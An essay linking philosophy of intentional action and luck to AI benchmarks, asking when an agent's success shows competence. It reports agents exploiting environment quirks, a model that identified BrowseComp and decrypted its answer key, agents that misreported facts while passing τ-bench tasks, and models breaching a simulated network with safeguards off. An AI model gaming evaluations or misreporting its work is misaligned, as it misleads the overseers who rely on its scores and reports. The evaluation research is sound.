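Intentional action seems to require less. The first person to press the wrongly wired light switch turns on the light intentionally, even though the switch has no record of success. Charlie, who learned to change a light bulb from a lucky misprint, also seems to act intentionally, although his reasons for trusting the instructions had nothing to do with whether they were correct. Defenders of the Knowledge Hypothesis have to deny that these actions are intentional, which is especially hard in the light switch case, or find some knowledge of means that both people have.

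If this is right, Bobby's case is harder to classify than Gibbons suggests. We could say that he didn't know the button would work but still set off the bomb intentionally, provided the satellite would have responded the same way every time. If that sounds wrong, it may be because the story still makes us think of a freak event.

### Temp and his helper

Even a perfectly dependable route may not be enough for knowledge. In an example from Pritchard, a man called Temp forms beliefs about a room's temperature by reading a thermometer. The thermometer is broken, and its reading fluctuates at random within a certain range. But a hidden helper controls the heating, and whenever Temp looks at the thermometer, the helper makes the room match the reading. Temp's beliefs are always true, and also safe. Pritchard still denies that Temp knows the temperature, because his beliefs should respond to the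 temperature, but instead the helper adjusts the temperature to match his beliefs.

Pritchard concludes that knowledge requires ability as well as safety, so a person's ability must deserve a significant degree of credit for their being right. Kelp (2013), in *Knowledge*, objects that Temp could meet this condition. Temp consulted an appropriate instrument, and we can suppose that he would have ignored a thermometer labelled as broken and been suspicious of a reading of minus twenty. A traveller who asks a sensible-looking stranger for directions contributes about as much, and Pritchard thinks she gains knowledge.

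Hudson, in *Saving Pritchard's anti-luck virtue epistemology*, agrees with Kelp that Pritchard's theory implies that Temp has knowledge, and argues that Pritchard needs a further requirement to avoid this result. Broncano-Berrocal (2014), in *Anti-Luck (Too Weak) Virtue Epistemology*, argues that Pritchard's ability condition doesn't guarantee the right direction of fit, which is what Pritchard added it to do.

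Direction of fit is probably not the whole problem, though. Someone can know when a train leaves by reading the timetable, even though the railway runs its trains to fit the timetable. Similarly, someone who knows that a good thermostat is set to 20 degrees can know how warm the room is. These people understand, at least roughly, why the number is right, while Temp thinks he is reading a working thermometer.

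Kelp's own version of the story also separates the helper's involvement from the direction of fit, because the helper would adjust the thermometer to match the room. The reading would then depend on the temperature, as it should. Kelp still thinks the man reading the thermometer lacks knowledge. This seems right on the man's first visit. But if the helper had been doing this for years and the thermometer had a long record of accuracy, the man would be in much the same position as the people who rely on the wrongly wired lamp.

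### The gunman's accomplice

Suppose the gunman has a helper too, who keeps a herd of pigs near the victim and drives it over him whenever the gunman misses. The gunman doesn't know about the helper. The victim now dies whether or not the bullet hits, so the gunman's success is both reliable and safe.

On Shepherd's definition, the death comes about non-deviantly, because the gunman normally succeeds in these circumstances, the route from miss to death always works, and his plan is among the causes. It's hard to see how Shepherd could deny that the killing is intentional. Sosa can deny it, because the death has nothing to do with how well the gunman aimed. Sosa's answer seems more natural, and not because we are secretly imagining a careless accomplice, since the killing seems to be the accomplice's and not the gunman's even if we are certain that the accomplice will never fail.

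But this may be because the accomplice is a person who chooses to kill. In the vase experiment by Sousa and colleagues, people saw much less intention when a boy threw the vase than when a squirrel knocked it over. To avoid this complication, we can replace the accomplice with a sensor that releases the pigs whenever a bullet misses the victim. The case then resembles one in which a bomb's main detonator fails but a backup that the bomber doesn't know about works. We would probably say that he set off the bomb intentionally. Shepherd could argue that the pigs are just an unusual backup.

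Pritchard's complaint about Temp doesn't apply to the gunman, because an action is supposed to make the world fit the agent's intention. Anscombe's director gets a building put up entirely through other people's work, and he does so intentionally because the workers follow his orders. If the gunman had hired the accomplice, or had found out about the pigs and relied on them, he too would have killed intentionally even when he missed.

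A closer counterpart to Temp would be a man whose helper foresees what is about to happen and makes him intend it. The man would always get what he intended without bringing any of it about.

### What keeps the route working?

The cases differ in what makes the route reliable, how much success depends on the agent's skill, and where else the route would work.

| Case | What keeps the route working | Does success depend on how well the agent performs? | Where the route works |
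|---|---|---|---|
| Creola | Two jokes that happen to cancel out | Yes, but noticing George's lies would make her wrong | Yes-or-no news about one trip |
| Robin | The wind and the tree | Yes | One bend |
| Bobby, once the satellite route is standard | The satellite | Hardly, since he only presses a button | Wherever people use such bombs |
| Temp | A helper who controls the heating | Only in reading the number | One room |
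| Gunman with an accomplice | A person with a herd of pigs | No, he only has to fire | Wherever the accomplice is waiting |

An agent who gets help can still succeed intentionally. Engineers design power steering to make up for drivers' weak arms, and people who use it still park intentionally, because where the car ends up depends on how they turn the wheel. The accomplice, by contrast, produces the same death however badly the gunman shoots.

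However, it may not be enough for success to depend on skill. Kelp mentions a helper with a wind machine who blows stray arrows back on target, but only if the archer shot them competently. Such a hit depends heavily on the archer's competence, but according to Kelp, Sosa would say it isn't apt, because the winds are not normal. If the gunman's accomplice followed a similar rule and released the pigs only when a gust had made a well-aimed shot miss, the death would depend on the gunman's aim, but it still wouldn't seem to display his marksmanship. Unlike a driver's steering, which determines where the car goes, his aim would determine only whether the accomplice steps in.

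Robin's shot falls between these cases. If a slightly different release would have made the arrow land in a slightly different place, he controls where it lands, much as the driver controls the car. If the tree would send almost any arrow to the target, he is more like the gunman with the accomplice. We know from the story only that his actual shot reliably hits, which is enough for Shepherd's account but perhaps not for Sosa's.

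Sosa's appeal to normal conditions also leaves room for disagreement about how widely a route must work. He could agree with Gibbons about the satellite, because once everyone relied on it, we would count it as part of normal conditions. Robin's wind and tree are normal only at one bend. But Shepherd thinks that all skill is skill in some circumstances, so he could say that being able to hit a target around only one bend is still a skill, though a very limited one.

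Practice may also matter here. If Robin has shot around this bend for years and kept the technique that worked, the wind and the tree are part of the reason he shoots as he does, even if he has never noticed them. His hits then look like the result of a skill he developed there. If this is his first visit, he learned his technique elsewhere, and it works at this bend only because the wind and the tree happen to cancel out. Shepherd's account treats the two shots alike because they were equally sure to hit, but it is easier to credit the practised Robin with the hit.

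## What has an AI agent shown when it succeeds through a quirk of its environment?

Robin's bend has counterparts in tests of AI agents. An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a language model, that carries out a task in several steps using tools such as a web browser. Researchers measure agents' abilities with benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a method for marking the results. Sometimes a task's setting contains an environment quirk, a feature that the designers did not plan and that helps the agent succeed.

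Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, mention a quirk in KernelBench, a benchmark in which agents write code for graphics processors. The designers had not cleared the correct answers from the processor's memory, so an agent's code could produce them by reading memory it was not supposed to use.

An agent might come to write such code in several ways. It might make a mistake that happens to copy a leftover answer, so that a failed attempt succeeds anyway, as the gunman's did. Training might have led it to write such code because it scored well, although nothing in the agent represents the leftover answers. Or it might notice the answers and write code to fetch them. The agent passes in all three cases, but we learn something different about what it can do from each.

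### An agent that does nothing

In the airline part of τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service, some tasks are deliberately impossible. For example, a customer may want to change a ticket that cannot be changed, and the agent is supposed to recognise this and refuse. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returns only empty responses counts as successful on these tasks. It passed 38 per cent of the airline tasks, while an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o model passed 35 per cent.

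The silent agent knows nothing about airline tickets, so it has no knowledge of means. It doesn't perform at all, so its success can't manifest competence. Whether it is reliable is less clear. On tasks where the booking should stay the same, doing nothing works every time and could not easily have failed. The success rate falls to 38 per cent only when we include tasks where the customer should get something. This is the generality problem again, and Shepherd avoids it here only because he also requires a plan to be among the causes of the success.

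The gunman at least made a competent attempt, and his shot caused the death, whereas the booking would have stayed the same if nobody had run the silent agent. A closer match would be a coding agent that is asked to stop a program from crashing. The agent blames the wrong line and rewrites it. Saving the change makes the computer rebuild the program, which happens to replace the damaged file that was causing the crashes. The agent tried to stop the crashes, and they stopped because of what it did. But any edit would have had the same effect, so this success doesn't show that the agent is good at finding faults, though it may be.

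Zhu and colleagues set two conditions for a sound benchmark. *Task validity* means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to measure. *Outcome validity* means that the agent gets a pass if and only if it has completed the task. Of the ten benchmarks they assessed, seven had flaws in task validity and seven had flaws in outcome validity.

Only task validity concerns successes like the gunman's. When outcome validity fails, the agent may not have succeeded at all, as if the gunman were credited with a killing while his victim was still alive. In SWE-bench Verified, for instance, agents have to fix faults in real software, and the fixes are marked by running tests. The tests can miss important cases, so an agent can pass while the fault remains. In another benchmark, SWE-Lancer, an agent could score 100 per cent without completing any task.

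Even perfect task validity would not guarantee that a particular success was due to skill. Suppose only good marksmen ever killed their targets. The gunman's success would then be evidence that he was a good marksman, but the pigs would still have killed the victim. Similarly, we can correctly infer from a benchmark result that an agent has an ability even if the agent didn't use it in the run that produced the result.

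### Circuits that need their laboratory

Some systems depend on a quirk because the process that produced them favoured whatever worked in one place. An early example comes from electronics rather than AI agents. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steadily repeating signal. Layzell used a board with ten transistors and a large number of switches for connecting them. A computer set the switches, scored the resulting circuit, and bred new arrangements from the best-scoring ones.

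The target was 25,000 cycles per second. Transistors connected at random hardly ever oscillate, so at first there would have been nothing to select. Layzell therefore also rewarded a strong output, even if it was only noise. Ten of the twenty runs produced real oscillators within one per cent of the target. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They were amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory, using metal tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. The signals stayed steady enough for the two milliseconds that each measurement lasted.

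These circuits failed as oscillators, but the scoring method did not detect this. It was not a fluke that they worked as radio receivers, since they did well in selection because they picked up the signals. Bird and Layzell regard them as a rare case of a device acquiring a new sense that nobody had designed. Whether the result counts as a success depends on whether we judge it by Layzell's aim or by the score.

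Other circuits did what Layzell wanted but depended on their surroundings in the laboratory. In earlier experiments, some circuits included the oscilloscope that was measuring them in their wiring, and stopped working when someone unplugged it. Some of the oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Replacing an oscillator's transistors with nominally identical ones could change its frequency by up to 30 per cent.

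The knowledge accounts don't apply to a circuit that needs the oscilloscope, because a circuit has no beliefs. Its reliability is a reason to call it competent, as long as the oscilloscope stays plugged in. This is systematic deviance, and the circuit resembles the practised Robin more than the visiting one, because selection kept the arrangements that worked in that laboratory. Ward's proposal about manifestation also counts the circuit as competent, because the best explanation of why it works reliably includes the oscilloscope, and each success comes about in the way that explanation describes.

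A circuit that an engineer designed to work on its own might have a broken connection that the oscilloscope happens to complete. It would need the oscilloscope just as much as the evolved circuit does, but its first success would look like a fluke, because the features that were supposed to make it work did not.

The evolved circuit is competent "in that laboratory", but that competence may have little value. All machines need something from their surroundings, and that is no fault in them. But people know to put a battery in a torch, and nobody would think to supply this circuit with an oscilloscope. This fits Sosa's view that the relevant conditions depend on when we value good performance. Bird and Layzell compare the circuits to organisms in habitats that hardly vary, where a narrow specialist can do very well, and they accept that the circuits do not always work elsewhere.

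AI agents can depend on their training environment in a similar way. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) discusses an agent that learned to play the video game CoinRun by trial and reward. (This Ward is an AI researcher, not the philosopher who wrote about manifestation.) The player has to collect a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and still went to the end.

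Unlike the circuits, this agent has a skill that works in new places, since it can still get past the obstacles. But using that skill no longer reliably gets it the coin. In its training levels, reaching the end manifested its competence, and it also got the coin because the designers had put one there. We could credit it with a very limited competence at collecting coins that works only when they are at the end. But anyone who inferred from its training record that it could find coins would have been wrong.

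### An agent that finds the answer key

An agent can also use a quirk deliberately. BrowseComp is an OpenAI benchmark of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Answers sometimes leak onto public pages, where an agent may come across them by accident. *LLM subverts evaluation* (2026) quotes a 2026 report by the AI company Anthropic on two cases in which its model Claude Opus 4.6 instead guessed that it was taking a test, worked out which one, and then found and decrypted the answer key. Anthropic knew of no earlier documented case of a model doing this.

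According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the model went through the benchmarks it knew and ruled out one after checking 122 of its questions. When it reached BrowseComp, it found the encryption method and password in publicly available code and wrote a program to decrypt the answers. Its web tool could not handle the encrypted file, so it looked for another copy and found one.

The model reached the answer by the route it had worked out and found a way round an obstacle, so nothing went wrong in the way the gunman's shot did. The case is like the version of the story in which the gunman notices the pigs and drives them towards his victim. The success is also intentional on the knowledge accounts, because the model had good grounds for thinking that the key would give it the answer. It wasn't in a Gettier case about the answer either, since someone who copies from a reliable answer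 key knows the answers.

People disagree about how much skill the model showed. flyingpenguin's *Anthropic Says AI Cracked Encryption! The Key Was in the Lock* calls Anthropic's account "disinformation". As its title suggests, using a password that anyone can look up is not breaking a cipher, which is a fair objection to headlines about cracked encryption. But the model also had to suspect that it was taking a test, identify the test and write a working program, all of which took skill.

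It was still the wrong skill. BrowseComp is meant to measure how well a model can track down an obscure fact, and a model that could find the answer key but was poor at ordinary research would get the same mark. If the key was hard to find on the web, finding it did show some of the intended ability. But the model needed to find it only once to answer every question in the benchmark, so the number of correct answers would no longer measure how good it was at finding things.

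Anthropic later examined whether the model could have answered such questions properly. In a revised system card, which describes the model's abilities and safety, Anthropic reports that an improved check found eleven unintended solutions in a test where several copies of the model worked together. The label "unintended" also covers ordinary leaks. When Anthropic reran the eleven problems with the leaks removed, the model still got eight right, and its overall score fell only from 86.81 to 86.57 per cent.

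On those eight problems, the model was like the good marksman whose victim was trampled by the pigs. It had the ability the test was meant to measure, but it did not use that ability to get its first answer. The difference matters little for judging whether the model can do this kind of research, because the corrected score is almost the same, but it matters more for predicting what the model will do when it gets stuck.

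### A head start on a hard test

A success can depend partly on a quirk and partly on the ability in question. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AI models try to break into. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed, whereas an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra completed 11, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

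Constantin reports that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier simulated networks. But they also had some help. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a setup error gave the model a head start. No security team defended the network, and the institute had switched off the safeguards that normally limit what the models will do.

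The institute concludes that the models can break into a more secure network without human help, by routes it did not intentionally leave for them. It calls this a rapid advance since April 2026, when a model first completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. It says the results do not reflect how the models perform with their safeguards on.

Success through a quirk of the environment doesn't always count against an agent. When a test has an intended solution, as most do, success by another route raises doubts about what the agent has shown. But Zero Energy was meant to test whether a model could find its own way into a network with no planted route, according to the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Every success therefore depends on a weakness that the designers did not plan, and finding such a weakness is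 the ability the institute wanted to measure.

The setup error is different because it changed where the models started, not what they had to find. If a climber starts on a ledge ten metres up and reaches the top, the climb from the ledge manifests her skill, but it doesn't show that she could have reached the ledge. Similarly, the models formed the hypotheses and built the tools themselves, so those parts of the success are theirs. But their success doesn't show whether they could have broken in from the intended starting point.

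If every run began with the same advantage, 12 successes out of 12 show only that GPT-6.2 Astra is reliable when it has that advantage. The failures of GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative, provided that it had the same advantage. They would show that the advantage was not enough by itself, and that the newer models succeeded because of an ability the older one lacked.

### Does the AI have to intend anything?

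We have been treating agents as if they try to do things and have plans. Some people doubt that AI systems have intentions at all, so it matters which of these verdicts would still hold if they have none.

Most of the verdicts about competence would hold even if AI agents have no intentions. For a success to manifest competence, there must be a standard of success, a disposition to meet it, and the right link between the disposition and the success. A sharp knife that cuts cleanly has all of these without intending anything. The people who built or tested a system can supply the standard, as they did with Layzell's oscillators. So we can say that the silent agent showed no skill at customer service, and that the CoinRun agent showed skill at getting past obstacles, without deciding whether either intended anything.

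We need more to say that Claude Opus 4.6 reached the answer key by its own plan, or that it used the key *in order to* get the answer. Ward and colleagues define intention for such cases in a way that they can apply to AI systems. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome by an action if some other action would have been just as good for it, had that other action also been guaranteed to cause the outcome. Suppose Alice waters her plants. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would not bother, so she intends to make them grow by watering them.

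The formal version compares the agent's actual policy, π, with an alternative, π′. A policy is a rule for choosing what to do. The agent intentionally causes a set of outcomes only if

*expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π′ with those outcomes fixed as they would be under π*

The definition allows the outcomes to be fixed in only some of the possible circumstances, and it requires that none of the fixed outcomes or circumstances be superfluous. This requirement excludes side effects. If Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and the fire destroys Alice's car, fixing the loss of the car does not help explain why he started the fire.

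Ward and colleagues illustrate the definition with an algorithm that recommends videos and earns 1 whenever the user watches. It can show comedy, drama or something addictive. Users prefer either comedy or drama, but will watch anything addictive. Always showing addictive videos earns 1 each time. Always showing users whichever of comedy or drama they don't like would earn 0, but it would also earn 1 if they were guaranteed to watch. The inequality therefore holds (1 ≤ 1), and the algorithm intends to make people watch. Suppose a user falls asleep with the app running, and this also earns 1. Ward and colleagues deny that the algorithm intentionally causes this, because the result comes from the environment, as it does for the silent agent, and would have happened whatever the algorithm had shown.

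The gunman case is harder for this definition. His shot did make a difference to whether the man died, and he would not have fired if the man had been certain to die anyway. Ward and colleagues let the verdict depend on how the agent pictures the situation, which is how they handle Chisholm's nephew, who does not realise that the pedestrian is his uncle. We could likewise say that the gunman's picture contained no pigs. But if he pictured only that firing would probably kill the man, then his picture contained no lungs either, and we still have to decide how much detail to include. Ward and colleagues say they are defining the intention *with which* an agent acts, which they distinguish from intentional action. We can use their definition to identify what an agent was after, but it may not be enough to determine whether the agent got it in the right way.

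Since we usually can't inspect how an AI system represents its situation, they also give a behavioural version: an agent intended an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome changes what the agent does. They prove that the two versions agree for any agent that would choose the best available policy however its environment changed, and that switches policies only when it gains by switching. Real systems meet these conditions at best approximately. The table below applies the behavioural version to the cases in this section, though the last row is a guess rather than a test result.

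| System | Outcome | Does it act differently if the outcome is guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|
| Silent agent | The booking stays the same | No, it never does anything |
| Evolved circuit | A high score | No, its connections are fixed |
| CoinRun agent trained with the coin always at the end | Getting the coin | No, it still runs to the end |
| CoinRun agent trained with coins in many places | Getting the coin | Yes, it stops heading for the end |
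| Claude Opus 4.6 | Getting the answer key | Presumably, since it would have no reason to look for one |

Some of these rows would be different under other definitions. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) starts from a legal definition by the philosopher Antony Duff, on which someone intends an outcome if they want it, believe that their action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. The paper argues that an agent could meet this definition without planning. The agent might count as wanting an outcome that its designers reward, and training makes it more likely to choose actions that lead to that outcome. By this standard, the CoinRun agent that ignored the coin may have intended to get it during training, because the coin earned the reward. Ward and colleagues conclude that it did not. The 2025 paper acknowledges that it may be a stretch to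 attribute beliefs to an agent with no model of what its actions lead to.

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) borrows the definition from Ward and colleagues but looks for intention in the design: an outcome is intentional if the algorithm is structured as it is in order to cause it. This may be useful for holding developers responsible, but it doesn't help with the BrowseComp case. Nobody at Anthropic built the model to find answer keys, and the question is whether the model itself was aiming at one. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) notes that a well-known textbook calls the attempt to formally define intention "the road to hell", and that researchers have not agreed on a definition.

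The behavioural test can also mislead. GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive when a user asked, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Because GPT-4 acted differently once the outcome was guaranteed, a naive use of the test implies that it had intended to teach the user how to make the explosive. More likely, it refused because the added sentence made the request look dangerous. The researchers had meant to change only what the user already knew, but they also changed the information GPT-4 had about the request.

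## How can a test tell an agent's competence from a helpful environment?

The philosophers' conditions for intentional success suggest ways to test an AI agent. We can repeat the task to find out whether the agent is reliable. We can test whether a success was safe by changing the surroundings slightly and seeing whether the agent still succeeds. If we suspect that a success depended on a quirk, we can remove the quirk. We can also read the record of the agent's steps to find out which route it took.

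### Repeating the task

A score from a single run is uncertain. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults. With one run per task, the score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they chose. Scores still varied when they turned off the deliberate randomness in how the models choose words.

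An average can also hide a large difference between agents. One agent might pass the same 60 tasks out of 100 every time, while another passes each of the 100 tasks 60 per cent of the time. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use a measure that separates them. If an agent succeeds in a fraction *p* of its runs on a task, its consistency on that task is

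*(2p − 1)²*

This score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The first agent would score 1 and the second 0.04. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task in τ-bench and GAIA, a benchmark of tasks such as web research and handling files. Consistency was low across all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Over two years of releases, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability.

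Repeating a test is a good way to expose one-off flukes, such as the edit that happened to make the computer replace a damaged file, but it doesn't expose a quirk of the environment that is always there. For example, the silent agent in τ-bench passes the impossible airline tasks every time. Low consistency doesn't prove that the successes were flukes either, since the sharpshooter's rare hits come from skill.

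### Moving the objects

Robotics has the clearest examples of what happens when testers change the surroundings. In LIBERO, a widely used benchmark, a simulated robot arm follows written instructions such as "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket". Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, point out that the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, apart from shifts in the objects' positions that are too small to see. A model could therefore score over 90 per cent by repeating movements from its training, without detecting where the objects were.

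Zhou and colleagues changed the objects' appearance and positions, the wording of the instructions, the tasks and the surroundings. The success rates of two models, OpenVLA and π0, fell to zero when objects swapped places. In one demonstration, they removed the salad dressing, and the robot still reached for the spot where the dressing usually stood and closed its gripper on air. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the robot made almost the same movements. Like the CoinRun agent, the robot had a skill that worked only while the designers kept things in their usual places.

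In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) made seven kinds of change to the original tasks. OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, succeeded 97.1 per cent of the time on the unchanged tasks, but only 59.7 per cent when they moved the camera and 37.2 per cent when they changed the arm's starting position. It still succeeded 81.5 per cent of the time when they reworded the instructions.

The model still succeeded when instructions were reworded largely because it paid little attention to the words. When Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank, it did much worse only on the longest tasks. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, its success rate fell almost to zero, and it tended to go for the original object. Success after a change is therefore weak evidence of competence unless we know that the agent uses whatever we changed.

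Robot tests also give a concrete meaning to "could easily have failed". Singh and Kanjilal (2026), in *RageVLA*, moved the target object by different distances and tested π0.5, the successor to π0. It succeeded in 91 per cent of runs when the object was 7 cm from its usual place, about 60 per cent at 14 cm, 40 per cent at 21 cm, 11 per cent at 28 cm and none at 35 cm. Its successes were fairly safe if only shifts of up to 7 cm count as nearby possibilities, but not if shifts of 28 cm count too. The experiment doesn't establish which shifts should count.

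Some newer models cope much better. Singh and Kanjilal trained their own model, RageVLA, on demonstrations in which they had rearranged the objects at random. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) describes a reasoning model that learned to control a robot. But PatchWAM, the model in *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026), still hardly ever succeeds when objects move, though it succeeds on 98.4 per cent of the original tasks. The table gives percentage success rates on LIBERO-PRO.

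| Model | Instruction reworded | Objects moved | Task changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 97 | 0 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 96 | 21 | 1 |
| PatchWAM | 97 | 9 | 5 |
| Reasoning model | 73 | 58 | 57 |
| RageVLA, smaller version | 93 | 59 | 52 |

Scores on LIBERO-Plus have risen too. The model in *Flex-π* (2026) succeeds on 88.6 per cent of the benchmark's 10,030 changed tasks. But developers can train for the changes. In *ZimaBlue* (2026), a model's success rate with moved cameras rose from 58.1 to 95.4 per cent after training on LIBERO-Plus's own variations. That model can handle those camera positions, as the practised Robin can shoot around his bend, but its new score is weaker evidence of how it would cope with a change nobody had trained it for.

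### Which changes are fair?

Zhou and colleagues concluded that the robots had memorised their movements, but *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a larger benchmark from the same team, notes that failures like grasping at air "do not by themselves establish memorization". It tested 17 models and found average drops of 25 to 42 percentage points when the change came before the robot started, and 17 to 33 points when it came partway through.

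A test can understate an agent's competence by including tasks that are impossible to complete. Singh and Kanjilal found that when LIBERO-PRO moves the target 35 cm in one direction, it is out of the arm's reach in five of the ten tasks. RageVLA succeeded in 44.5 per cent of all runs with that shift, but in 83 per cent of those where success was possible.

Singh and Kanjilal also found a problem with the changed tasks. Programs that run the benchmark often take the instruction from the task's file name, which stays the same when the task changes, so the robot receives the old instruction but is marked against the new goal. If it is told to fetch the soup and does so, the failing mark doesn't show a lack of competence. On the public leaderboard, π0.5 scores 1 per cent on changed tasks, but someone who re-ran the test with the new instructions got 26 per cent. They took that figure from an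 online discussion and couldn't determine which leaderboard entries had the problem, so some models' scores in the last column of the table may be too low.

Changing a test can introduce a new quirk. According to *ELMO* (2026), instructions in LIBERO-Plus can contain leftover labels that identify the change, such as a code for the camera position. A model could learn to use these labels, so the researchers removed them before testing.

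Combining changes raises the same difficulty. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, π0.5 succeeded in 70.0 per cent of trials under one change and 92.5 per cent under another, but only 12.5 per cent under both together. The drop might reveal a weakness that neither change reveals alone, or the two changes together might have made most of the tasks nearly impossible. All five models tested under both changes scored between 9 and 13 per cent, although they work quite differently, which is some evidence for the second explanation.

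Even when a task is possible and the instruction is right, a failure may not show that the agent lacks the competence. When Fei and colleagues blacked out all the robots' cameras, success fell almost to zero, but that doesn't show that the robots can't pick up soup when they can see it. When the researchers blacked out only the camera overlooking the scene, three models still succeeded between 43 and 67 per cent of the time, using the camera on the robot's wrist.

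The psychologist Chaz Firestone discussed this problem before these benchmarks existed, in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). Firestone borrows cognitive science's distinction between competence, which is what a system knows or can do, and performance, which is what it does on a particular occasion. A fluent speaker who garbles a sentence when tired still knows the grammar. Firestone uses the distinction to ask when a machine's strange mistakes show that it lacks an ability and when they are only superficial.

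It helps to try the same changes on people. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against judging machines by an inflated idea of what humans can do. Someone operating the arm by watching a screen might also do badly at first if the camera had moved. If so, we shouldn't treat the robot's failure as proof that it can't pick things up.

Every competence depends on some conditions, and Shepherd's account leaves us to judge which circumstances to include. A practical test can sensibly start with the circumstances in which people will use the agent. Bowls move around in a kitchen, so a robot that can only fetch a bowl from one exact spot isn't competent at fetching bowls there. The same robot may be competent in a factory where a machine always puts the bowl in that spot.

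### Removing the quirk

If we know what the quirk in the environment is, we can remove it and run the test again. Suppose an agent passes 70 of 100 tasks, but only 40 after we remove the quirk. If those 40 were all among the original 70, then the other 30 successes, or 43 per cent of the 70, depended on the quirk.

We can't tell from the two totals whether the 40 tasks the agent passed after the repair were all among the 70 it passed before. It failed 30 tasks the first time, and it might have passed all of those after the repair. Only 10 of its 70 original successes would then have survived, a loss of 86 per cent. So we have to compare the results task by task.

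We also have to rule out chance. Suppose an agent has a 70 per cent chance of passing each of 100 tasks, whether or not the quirk is there. If we run it once with the quirk and once without, it will on average pass 21 tasks in the first run that it fails in the second (100 × 0.7 × 0.3), even though removing the quirk made no difference. Repeated runs with and without the quirk would show that its success rate on each task hadn't changed.

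The repair must not make the tasks harder in some other way. For example, to stop a research agent from finding leaked answers, we might block websites that it also needs for honest research. We can check for this by giving the repaired tasks to people who never used the leak. If they also do worse than on the original tasks, the repair has made honest work harder.

Suppose we have dealt with all this, and 30 successes really did depend on the quirk. We know only that the agent *can* pass the other 40 tasks without the quirk, and it may still have used the quirk the first time. If it did, it has the competence, but its original successes didn't manifest it, as with Claude Opus 4.6 and the eight problems it could solve without the unintended help.

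Removing an input doesn't always show whether a model relies on it. RageVLA receives camera images and a list of where each object is. When Singh and Kanjilal removed the list in the standard layouts, the model succeeded in 96.5 per cent of 200 runs, the same rate as with the list. But when they kept the list and shuffled the positions in it, success fell to 21.5 per cent, even though the images were still correct. The model had therefore been relying on the list, though it could succeed without it.

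So making something wrong can show whether the agent uses it, whereas taking it away shows whether the agent needs it. We could also replace a leaked answer key with a false one. If the agent starts giving the false answers, it was copying. If it doesn't, the result is harder to interpret, because an agent that checks the key against its own work might reject the false answers.

### Reading the record of steps

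These experiments show how an agent tends to work, but we need a record of the run to learn how it reached a particular success. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) examines research agents' searches step by step and marks where they come across the benchmark's name, the text of a question or the answer itself. This method can show that an agent saw a leaked answer, but not that it relied on it, since it may already have worked the answer out.

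Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, looked for what they call corrupt success, in which an agent reaches the correct end state but breaks the procedure's rules. They ran three models four times on each of τ-bench's airline and shopping tasks, then used GPT-5 to check the conversations for violations, such as breaking company policy or reporting information inaccurately. Between 27 and 78 per cent of the successes contained a violation, depending on the model and the kind of task. On the shopping tasks, GPT-5's success rate fell from 79 to 58 per cent when only successes without violations counted, and Mistral Large 3's fell from 68 to 16 per cent.

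In one airline task, a customer falsely claims to be a Gold member and demands compensation for a delay. GPT-5 looked up her profile, which listed her as a regular member, but referred her to a human representative with a note calling her a Gold member. It passed because it had looked up the profile and left the database unchanged.

Corrupt success differs from lucky success. Kimi K2 Thinking, another of the models, moved a customer to the right flight but told him it left at 5 p.m. when it actually left at 11 p.m. That is a serious mistake, but choosing the right flight may still have manifested skill. The coding agent whose edit happened to restore a damaged file, by contrast, succeeded by luck without breaking any rule.

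Cao and colleagues found some accidental successes. In one, a simulated customer asks to cancel a ticket, which the rules don't allow. GPT-5 refuses and eventually offers her a new booking. She accepts, but her message also contains the marker that ends the conversation, so GPT-5 never gets to make the booking. It passes because the database is unchanged, and the final score doesn't show that the success was accidental. If GPT-5 had made the booking, which Cao and colleagues consider legitimate, it would have failed.

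Human reviewers agreed with the judge on 124 of the 131 airline successes it had flagged as corrupt. But they rechecked only the flagged cases, so they couldn't find violations the judge had missed. Missed violations matter here because GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the models tested, and it had the best results. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) also found that AI judges tend to accept confident claims of success from agents that have failed.

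Cao and colleagues also acknowledge that checking what an agent does and says can't reveal bad reasoning that happens to lead to the right result. An agent in a Gettier case could therefore pass without any violations.

### Putting the tests together

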